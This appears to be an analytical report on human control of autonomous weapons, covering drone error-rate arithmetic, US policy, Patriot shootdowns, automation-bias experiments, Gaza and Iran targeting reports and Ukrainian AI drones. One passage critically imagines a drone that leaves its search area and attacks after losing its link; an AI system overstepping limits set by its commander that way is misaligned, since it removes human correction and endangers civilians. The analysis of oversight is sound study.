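Expected wrong attacks = look-alikes per square kilometre × area × error rate

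For 100 square kilometres, that is 0.5 × 100 × 0.02 = 1.

| Search area | Look-alikes | Expected wrong attacks | With a reviewer who catches 80% | Chance of at least one wrong attack, without and with the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 km² | 50 | 1 | 0.2 | 64%, 18% |
| 10 km² | 5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10%, 2% |

The calculation assumes that the drone searches the whole area, examines each look-alike once, and has enough munitions to attack everything it misidentifies. It treats the density and error rate as the same everywhere, and assumes that the reviewer sees every proposed attack and catches the same share of errors in both areas. It doesn't estimate how many errors real reviewers catch. The last column also assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

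On these assumptions, cutting the area to 20 square kilometres would reduce the expected number of wrong attacks as much as the reviewer does, but the drone could miss the tanks, which might be in the other 80. If the commander responded by searching the full 100 square kilometres in ten missions, the expected number of wrong attacks would go back up to one. Dividing the search helps only if someone learns something about each part before sending the drone there.

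A drone that circles for hours has more chances to be wrong. If it examined all 50 look-alikes once an hour for ten hours, with a fresh 2% chance of error each time, it would wrongly attack about nine of them. The true figure might be lower, because software that correctly identified a tractor at noon will probably do so again at one o'clock. It might be higher on a busy road, where new vehicles keep arriving.

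The assumption that matters most for a catastrophe is that mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that the software works perfectly on 49 days out of 50, but after snow it mistakes every look-alike for a tank. The average is still one wrong attack per mission, but the drone makes all 50 on the one bad day. Limiting the drone to three strikes would cap the wrong attacks at three. This is a good reason for a limit on the number of engagements, which the ICRC and several governments wanted to put back into the draft.

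Even if each drone stays within its limit, though, a thousand drones running the same software over the same snow could make 3,000 wrong attacks. To restrict the scale of a disaster, the limit has to apply to the combined attacks of all the weapons that one decision activates.

### The American standard

US policy doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

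In a 2018 paper the US government explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions within one weapon. Judgement means a broader human decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise or operate such a weapon must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

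The directive is much more specific about the process a new autonomous weapon must go through.

1. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and of research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the project.
2. Testers check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator.
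3. Before the weapon enters service, the heads of policy and of acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again.
4. If its behaviour changes, for instance through further machine learning, testers must evaluate it again.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for an urgent military need, and a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. The directive exempts supervised defences such as Phalanx from these reviews, and it doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons.

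The Pentagon's January 2023 revision of the directive lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported. Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 primer, was by then running the Pentagon office responsible for the policy. He called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

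Step 2 is a stricter safeguard than most countries have published. It requires a weapon to stay within the limits its commander sets, but the directive doesn't restrict how wide those limits may be. A drone that reliably stayed inside a province for a week could pass the same test as one that stayed on a single road for twenty minutes.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the yearly review is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That aim differs from ensuring that a person exercises judgement, since a weapon can follow its commander's orders even when the commander knows very little about what it will hit.

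Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited human judgement. The deadline passed in early September. The new version was still not public on 27 September, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's article *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, which drew on the Washington Post.

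Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring in software that finds and ranks targets, which currently falls outside the definition if a person gives the final approval. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a House bill would tell the Pentagon to update the directive but let it decide much of the detail, while a Senate bill is more specific.

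In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may also require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the reply could both be true, since the official was describing current systems.

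A person can stop a weapon only if someone has been assigned to monitor it. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them designed to identify targets. Officials from three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and not from Directive 3000.09. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten are a small sample of more than 300.

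### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing the goal of control with "meaningful human command". They argue that control suits machines with little autonomy, and that insisting on it gives up the speed that militaries want autonomous systems for. Control also depends on communications that an enemy will try to cut.

Hepworth and colleagues want machines to work under mission command, a philosophy with roots in the Prussian army that NATO and many Western militaries now say they follow. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result they want and the risks they will accept. Subordinates then work out how to achieve that result, and may depart from the plan when circumstances change. Machines would do the same within the commander's intent, and could divide a mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

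They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must report back with a recommendation. Dust later slows it down, which adds 2% to 3%, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, which the commander approves afterwards.

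This behaviour is probably what anyone would want in an ambulance, but it would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a commander has told a drone to ask before leaving its search area. The drone spots what looks like a tank 7% beyond the boundary, loses its link, and attacks because destroying tanks is the purpose of the mission. The search-area calculation works only if the boundary is firm, and here the drone disregards the boundary just when nobody can correct it.

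The proposal also conflicts with control over effects. Hepworth and colleagues aim to shape the machine's decisions with constraints and preferences like those that guide the commander, rather than to predict what it will do, which they say may not always be possible. The ICRC would ask how a commander who can't predict a weapon's behaviour can anticipate and limit its effects. Shaping a machine's preferences might make it safer, but it doesn't answer that question.

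Mission command works between people partly because subordinates share their commander's training and culture, and because a court can punish them. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of mission command's main principles, doesn't apply to machines, and write instead about a commander's confidence in the system. They place accountability in the whole military unit and its established rules. That may help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it could also spread responsibility so widely that no officer feels much of it.

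They are right that constant supervision is often impractical, but the ICRC and the governments that want to keep limits on area and time also accept this. The criticism works best against Sharkey's stricter standard. A military could adopt the useful part of their idea by having commanders explain a mission's purpose as well as its limits, and still forbid the weapon to cross those limits on its own.

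### Can control have a score?

If control has several parts, one way to measure it is to score each part and combine the scores. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (October 2026) tried this for state cyber operations in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. They scored each operation from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and took a weighted average.

| Dimension | Weight | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
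| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understand | 0.25 | Nobody documented the system's behaviour before its use | Its behaviour is documented for all the conditions of use |
| Predict | 0.25 | Its choice of targets is opaque to the user | The user can list the targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | A designated operator can abort at any time |
| Time | 0.10 | Actions become irreversible as soon as they are visible | The user has hours or more to react |
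| Audit | 0.10 | No log of its actions survives | An outside body can review every action |

The score must then exceed a threshold:

Threshold = 0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − 1/*R*)

Here *p* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With *p* at 0.85 and *R* at 15, the threshold is 0.875. If the target is certainly civilian, the threshold rises to 0.98.

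All eleven real operations failed, with scores from 0.19 to 0.66. They included Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, which scored 0.44. The only system to pass was an imaginary, carefully governed network defence, at 0.91. Nayak and colleagues then had three copies of a language model score the same cases independently. The copies rated every real operation even lower, and gave the imaginary system only 0.80 to 0.82, so it failed too. Nayak's team concludes that it remains open whether any deployable system could pass. The copies agreed closely with one another, but this is weak evidence for the method because copies of one model are likely to judge cases in similar ways.

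Nayak and colleagues call the weights "illustrative, not fitted", and all of the real operations still fail when the weights are varied. The threshold, an *R* of 15, is harder to defend because it treats military advantage and civilian harm as if they had a common unit, which they don't. The role of *p* is stranger still, because with *p* at 0.85, a sufficiently well-controlled system passes even though one of its targets is probably civilian. The law forbids attacking such a target, however good the abort switch is.

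Averaging can also hide a total failure in one dimension behind high scores in the others. A weapon that scored 1 on everything except Time, where it scored 0, would get 0.90 and clear the 0.875 threshold. Its operator would have no time to press the stop button, even if the button worked perfectly. Nayak and colleagues recognise the general problem and require a separate check on each dimension as well as the total.

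## Does a person who approves a strike control it?

Human approval, like a stop button, prevents a mistaken strike only if the person notices the mistake. The evidence on how often people do comes from air-defence crews who shot down the wrong aircraft, experiments on how people treat a computer's advice, and disputed reports about Gaza and Iran. It suggests that people catch some errors, but do badly when they see only what the machine shows them and have seconds to decide.

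### Two mistakes with Patriot

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept warheads at the edge of space in a nuclear war, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on air defence for more than 35 years. Patriot operates lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to control step by step.

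Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They launched a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

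The British inquiry, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They were fully trained, but the Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

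American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). So the operators had a choice, and they chose as their superiors expected. But their main evidence that the threat was real was the same screen that showed it. The officers who dealt with NORAD's false alarm in 1979 could check it against other sensors.

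Commanders then wanted an extra check before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered crews to make the launchers ready, intending only to prepare. According to Hawley, the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would happen once the launchers were ready. The first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot.

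This safeguard required a person to take a deliberate step, and the person took it without realising it was the decision to fire. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair and blames an organisation that had naively trusted its system and failed to prepare crews to supervise it.

The operator's job is harder when threats are rare, because even a low error rate can make many of the alarms false. In the 30 days of the war, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's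 eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. An operator who trusted the system every time would have been right about the nine missiles but would also have approved the two engagements that killed three airmen.

The board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, since none of the nine caused damage or deaths. It still wanted operators to have more oversight and control, because a largely automatic protocol designed for heavy missile attacks didn't suit airspace full of friendly aircraft. Direct human control can also fail to prevent friendly fire. In a separate incident in the same war, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

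### From operator to supervisor

An Army briefing after the shootdowns acknowledged that, after twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, Patriot officers' ability to track everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley recalls that the general in charge of air-defence training asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

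In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems with automated features and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators across air defence went from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may do very little for weeks and then have seconds to judge whether a computer is wrong, although the computer has processed far more data than the operator has seen. Bode and Watts also worry that militaries have come to accept this as normal, which could weaken whatever standard of human control governments eventually agree on.

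Like other definitions of control, this one requires that a person understand the weapon and the situation and be able to abort, but it also emphasizes being able to question the machine's choice. Two cases involving airliners show how easily these conditions can be missing.

In July 2014, a Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. The launcher was apparently operating without the command vehicle and separate large radar that a Buk battery normally includes, so its crew may have known little more than that something was flying at 33,000 feet. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner with a Tor-M1 system, killing 176. The system can reportedly launch a missile eight seconds after identifying a target. Iranian officials blamed human error, which may be accurate but explains little about what a person could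 have got right in that time.

Having the authority to refuse can give a person just as little control. The Patriot crew in Kuwait were allowed to hold fire, but a real missile might have killed them if they had. If they fired and were wrong, they could show that they had followed the rules. People in that position have reason to approve what the machine proposes, even when no one orders them to.

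Bode and Watts's cases show that a person can supervise an air-defence system while having almost no real control over it. They can't show how often this happens, because Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, and crews rarely publicise the occasions when someone correctly held fire.

### Testing people with wrong advice

Experiments can measure this more directly, because researchers know when the machine is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

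1. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five examples.
2. They then saw ten more aircraft, partly hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one.
3. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.
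4. Participants could keep their answer or change it.

They changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people easier to sway. Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, and these figures measure influence rather than automation bias.

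A follow-up measured the mistakes. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the civilians. (Kahn and colleagues also give figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they include rounds in which the AI was right.)

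This result is good news for supporters of human approval. Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But several features of the experiment probably made the task easier than approving real strikes.

The cadets committed themselves to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas someone approving a target usually sees the machine's choice first. The advice was also wrong half the time. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate, because they stop checking. A targeting system good enough to use would therefore be harder to supervise than the one in the experiment. The count also includes only people who switched answers, so it would miss a mistake that a cadet and the AI both made from the start, even though in a war the strike would have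 gone ahead.

It is also uncertain how much of the difference was due to training. West Point selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice examples right while the civilians got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it can't remove every difference between the groups. The cadets weren't serving officers, and the researchers had prepared the answers labeled "AI".

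Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although in the experiment that description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be sensible to trust a tested adviser more. But an approver who trusts a system because someone else tested it is relying on the testers, so the approval adds less protection than it seems to.

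Expertise helps people resist automation bias in other fields too. Nine of the studies covered in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs.

People may also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report such "algorithm aversion" in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians', but those figures are probably too high because the analysis seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would produce about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis.

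In the best-known example of people rejecting good information, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it. But the Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts quote, concluded that Aegis couldn't determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement. Aegis did correctly record that the aircraft was climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending, so on either account people introduced an error that the system hadn't made.

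### Lavender and the war in Iran

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a check of a sample found about 10% of its choices wrong. They also said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

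The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that it met the legal definition. Kahn and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about West Point, say in a footnote that reports that reviews lasted seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

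If the officers' account is right, even an attentive reviewer could have caught few mistakes. Checking that the target was a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a police officer or a cousin using a fighter's old phone. If 10% of its 37,000 choices were wrong, the software marked 3,700 people by mistake, though it marked many people whom Israel didn't attack.

Kahn and colleagues' explanation is less critical of the reviewers, but the problem remains. Software that scores people needs a cut-off, and a commander who lowers it has decided to accept more mistakes in order to get more targets. A reviewer might then spend an hour on a file and properly approve a strike on an innocent man, because his score was above the cut-off and nothing in the file contradicted it. The most important human decision in such a system may be where to set the cut-off, and that decision isn't made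 separately for each target.

The evidence on Iran is thinner. In the 2026 war, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, say it gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Jungherr and colleagues write that the strikes were "reportedly" based on AI-enabled target selection, and mention reports of civilian casualties. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, refers to reports linking military AI in Iran and Gaza to serious harm to civilians. None of these sources traces a particular death to a software recommendation or reports how long anyone spent reviewing one.

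| Claim | Who makes it | How well established |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel used software to help select people to attack | Unnamed officers; the military acknowledges a database used by analysts | Agreed in part; the software's role is disputed |
| Reviews in Gaza often took about 20 seconds | Unnamed officers | Disputed by the military and by Kahn and colleagues |
| About 10% of Lavender's choices were wrong | Unnamed officers | Unconfirmed |
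| The US used Maven to speed up targeting in Iran | Bloomberg, cited by Kahn and colleagues | Reported; details of human review are missing |
| AI recommendations caused civilian deaths in Iran | Stop Killer Robots points to reports of a link | Not established |

The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions doesn't fill this gap, because it could be true even if the human's review lasted 20 seconds. Staffing gives some idea of the pressure on reviewers. Before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. For the same number of targets, each person therefore handles about a hundred times as many. Much of the old staff's work was presumably moving information around, which software can do safely. But if some of those people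 also caught mistakes, the software now has to catch them too.

### How to make approval count

The cadets' results make the evidence for training the most encouraging. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained and had learned to trust the screen, which shows that the content of training matters as much as the amount. Exercises should include false alarms that the machine reports with high confidence, and should reward crews for holding fire. Bode and Watts regard strict training as necessary but "not a panacea", because it cannot give an operator more than eight seconds to decide.

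Better displays can help too. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the best designs lead people to check the machine's output for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A promising approach is to show the operator the original image and ask for a judgement before revealing the software's answer. Both aircraft experiments did this, but neither tested whether it led to fewer errors than showing the answer first.

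A minimum review time would rule out 20-second approvals. Support for it comes mostly from the British inquiry's view that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but the same delay could kill a crew facing a real missile. The rule makes more sense for a planned strike on a house, where waiting ten minutes seldom matters much. Even then, it wouldn't ensure a careful review, because a tired analyst could spend the ten minutes looking at something else.

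A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each catches 80% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. But if they look at the same screen and share the same training, they may miss the same errors, and nearly 20% could get through. The second review that commanders introduced after the Tornado shootdown failed for a related reason. The officer at headquarters was responding to the same false track as the batteries. A second reviewer needs a separate source of information, such as the flight plans of friendly aircraft, and the power to block the strike.

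Recording refusals would at least expose approval that has become automatic. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, later checks suggest that 100 were wrong, and reviewers refused ten. Even if every refusal was correct, they caught at most 10% of the errors. But refusal counts alone could mislead, because reviewers who know they are being counted may refuse a few targets at random. Planting errors is a better test. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A military could plant errors in target files during training and remove reviewers who approved too many of them. Outsiders might still be unable to rely on such records.

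### Is poor review better than none?

A supporter of human approval can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a bad check saves lives. If 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, a reviewer who notices only 20 of them still prevents 20 wrongful attacks.

This reply is right if the reviewer's presence doesn't change anything else. But commanders may accept a less accurate system because a person checks its work, and even a small drop in accuracy can cancel out the benefit of a weak check. If the number of wrong proposals rose from 100 to 125 and the reviewer still caught 20%, 100 wrongful attacks would go ahead, as many as with the better software and no reviewer. A government that wants to rely on human approval should therefore test the software as if nobody would review its proposals.

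A person sometimes also makes the outcome worse. A commentary in War on the Rocks cites ship defences such as Phalanx as an example, and warns that an illusion of control can distract from other solutions. The warning fits the Patriot batteries on standby, where commanders believed they had added a human check even though they had left the automatic mode on.

Reviewers can prevent a catastrophe without catching every error if they notice a pattern and stop the whole attack. Imagine a swarm that keeps mistaking farm lorries for military ones. If a reviewer has a 20% chance of catching each mistake, independent of the others, the chance of missing all of the first ten is about 11%, and the chance of missing all of the first twenty is about 1%. Even a mediocre reviewer would then probably stop a massacre early. But the chances may not be independent, because someone who sees nothing wrong with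 the first lorry may see nothing wrong with the tenth. The calculation also assumes that one person sees every lorry. If eighty operators share the work, each might refuse one odd target and never learn that the others had too. Someone would need to collect the refusals and have the power to call off the swarm.

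## What is lost if every attack must wait for a person?

A person needs a radio link to a swarm to approve its targets or call it off, and an enemy will try to cut that link. A military that requires a person to approve every target will therefore lose some of its strikes. Against fast missiles, the people the weapon is defending could die while it waits for approval. The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how large these losses are. If a person still picks the target, a military keeps most of the advantage of autonomy at short range but loses much of it at long range and in missile defence.

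### The last few hundred metres

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches video from its camera and radios commands back. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone may be 200 metres from the jammer but 10 kilometres from its pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

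Terminal guidance lets the drone finish its attack without the pilot.

1. The pilot flies towards the target and finds it on the screen.
2. The pilot flips a switch, and software on the drone locks on to the image of the target.
3. The software follows the target and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails.

A Ukrainian company makes a module that does this for about $50 to $100. At 100 km/h, a drone crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. It may be impossible to stop the drone in that time, but a person has already chosen the target, so a rule requiring a person to approve each attack would allow it. Jamming is a strong argument against requiring a person to keep control until impact, but a much weaker one against requiring a person to choose the target.

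The benefit of terminal guidance is uncertain. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10–15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots manage 30–50%. Several interviewees agreed that autonomous navigation raises the rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are estimates by soldiers and companies, some of which make the equipment, not results from measured trials. In 2024 a Ukrainian official had predicted hit rates of around 80%, according to a Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, so the 70–80% estimate may partly reflect what people expected.

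Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports better records, which he kept as a volunteer with a Ukrainian drone team that flew without such guidance. The team's drones hit the intended target on 43% of sorties, and enemy jamming brought down the drone on another 31%. If the jammed drones had hit their targets as often as the others, the hit rate would have been 43 ÷ 69, or about 62%. Defeating enemy jamming would therefore have raised the team's hit rate by about half, whereas many of CSIS's figures imply a fourfold or greater improvement.

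Guidance might have helped in other ways, though. The team turned down some missions because of expected interference, bad weather or technical faults, and counting those requests lowers its success rate to between 20% and 30%. Software can also steer better than a pilot whose video arrives two or three seconds late. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot who attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

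Another pilot, whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground, Euromaidan Press reported. He expected wider use of fibre-optic drones, which a person controls all the way to the target through a trailing cable that can't be jammed. But the cable can snag, the drone can't easily circle or turn back, and Jajcay found that 10 kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price. A cable also can't reach a supply road 150 kilometres behind the front.

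### What people still choose in Ukraine

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI-enhanced autonomy, out of nearly two million drones it contracted for that year. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), large-scale use of AI targeting began in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing drones. The person's role differs greatly between these systems.

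| System | What a person chooses | What the software does | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-range drone with terminal guidance | A particular target, seen on video | Steers into it if the link fails | Demonstrations and several accounts from users |
| Interceptor tested near Kharkiv | A particular enemy drone, and when to attack it | Guides the interceptor, identifies the drone and hits it | Ukraine's defence ministry |
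| Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of over 200 km | At least a rough area to search | Finds, tracks and attacks military targets | Weapons analysts; no clear account of whether anyone confirms each target |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut in 2024 | The programme, before launch | Everything else | One drone engineer's claim |

The Hornet matters most here because Ukraine uses it in large numbers. A defence source told the publisher Janes that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and let AI direct them onto military targets as they found them (BBC remarks relayed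 in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If nobody confirms the targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon by any ordinary definition.

RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) calls such drones semi-autonomous and reports that analysts had assessed 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in southern and eastern Ukraine in May 2026. Dividing this by the number of Hornets launched wouldn't give a hit rate, because the two figures cover different places and periods, and many strikes leave no public evidence. Still, the campaign seems to have worked. Russia had its first net loss of territory in years in May, though Ukraine was improving in other ways too.

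Ukraine's official position is that a human must make any decision to strike. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* says that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. It also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the rules cover only some systems. Governments have often used the phrase "decision to strike" broadly enough to include an officer sending Hornets to a stretch of road.

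The Bakhmut claim comes from the engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who told New Scientist that the drones had no connection to anyone and that "everything it sees will be killed". He said a later inspection by piloted drones found that the earlier ones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Nobody else has publicly confirmed his account.

If a person had to approve each target, Ukraine could keep its short-range guidance and its interceptors. But it would either lose the Hornets' ability to find targets when out of contact with their operators, or have to fit each Hornet with a link that Russia couldn't jam. That would be a serious loss for a country fighting a larger army on its own land, and Ukrainian soldiers would bear part of it.

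### Seconds to stop a missile

Missile defence is the clearest case in which requiring a person to approve each attack can defeat a weapon's purpose. The table shows how much time a defender has, at typical speeds, when a threat is 20 kilometres away and when it is 1.5 kilometres away, roughly the range of a ship's gun. The Shahed is a slow attack drone of Iranian design that Russia launches in large numbers.

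| Threat | Assumed speed | Time from 20 km | Time from 1.5 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shahed | 50 metres per second | 400 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Subsonic missile | 300 metres per second | 67 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 900 metres per second | 22 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

The radar, the computer and the weapon use up part of that time. A person who needed ten seconds to check a supersonic missile might approve the shot too late. For this reason, Singapore objected in Geneva to wording that people should remain able to act on their judgement while a system operates. It argued that a person is unlikely to have the "cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully" in such a short window.

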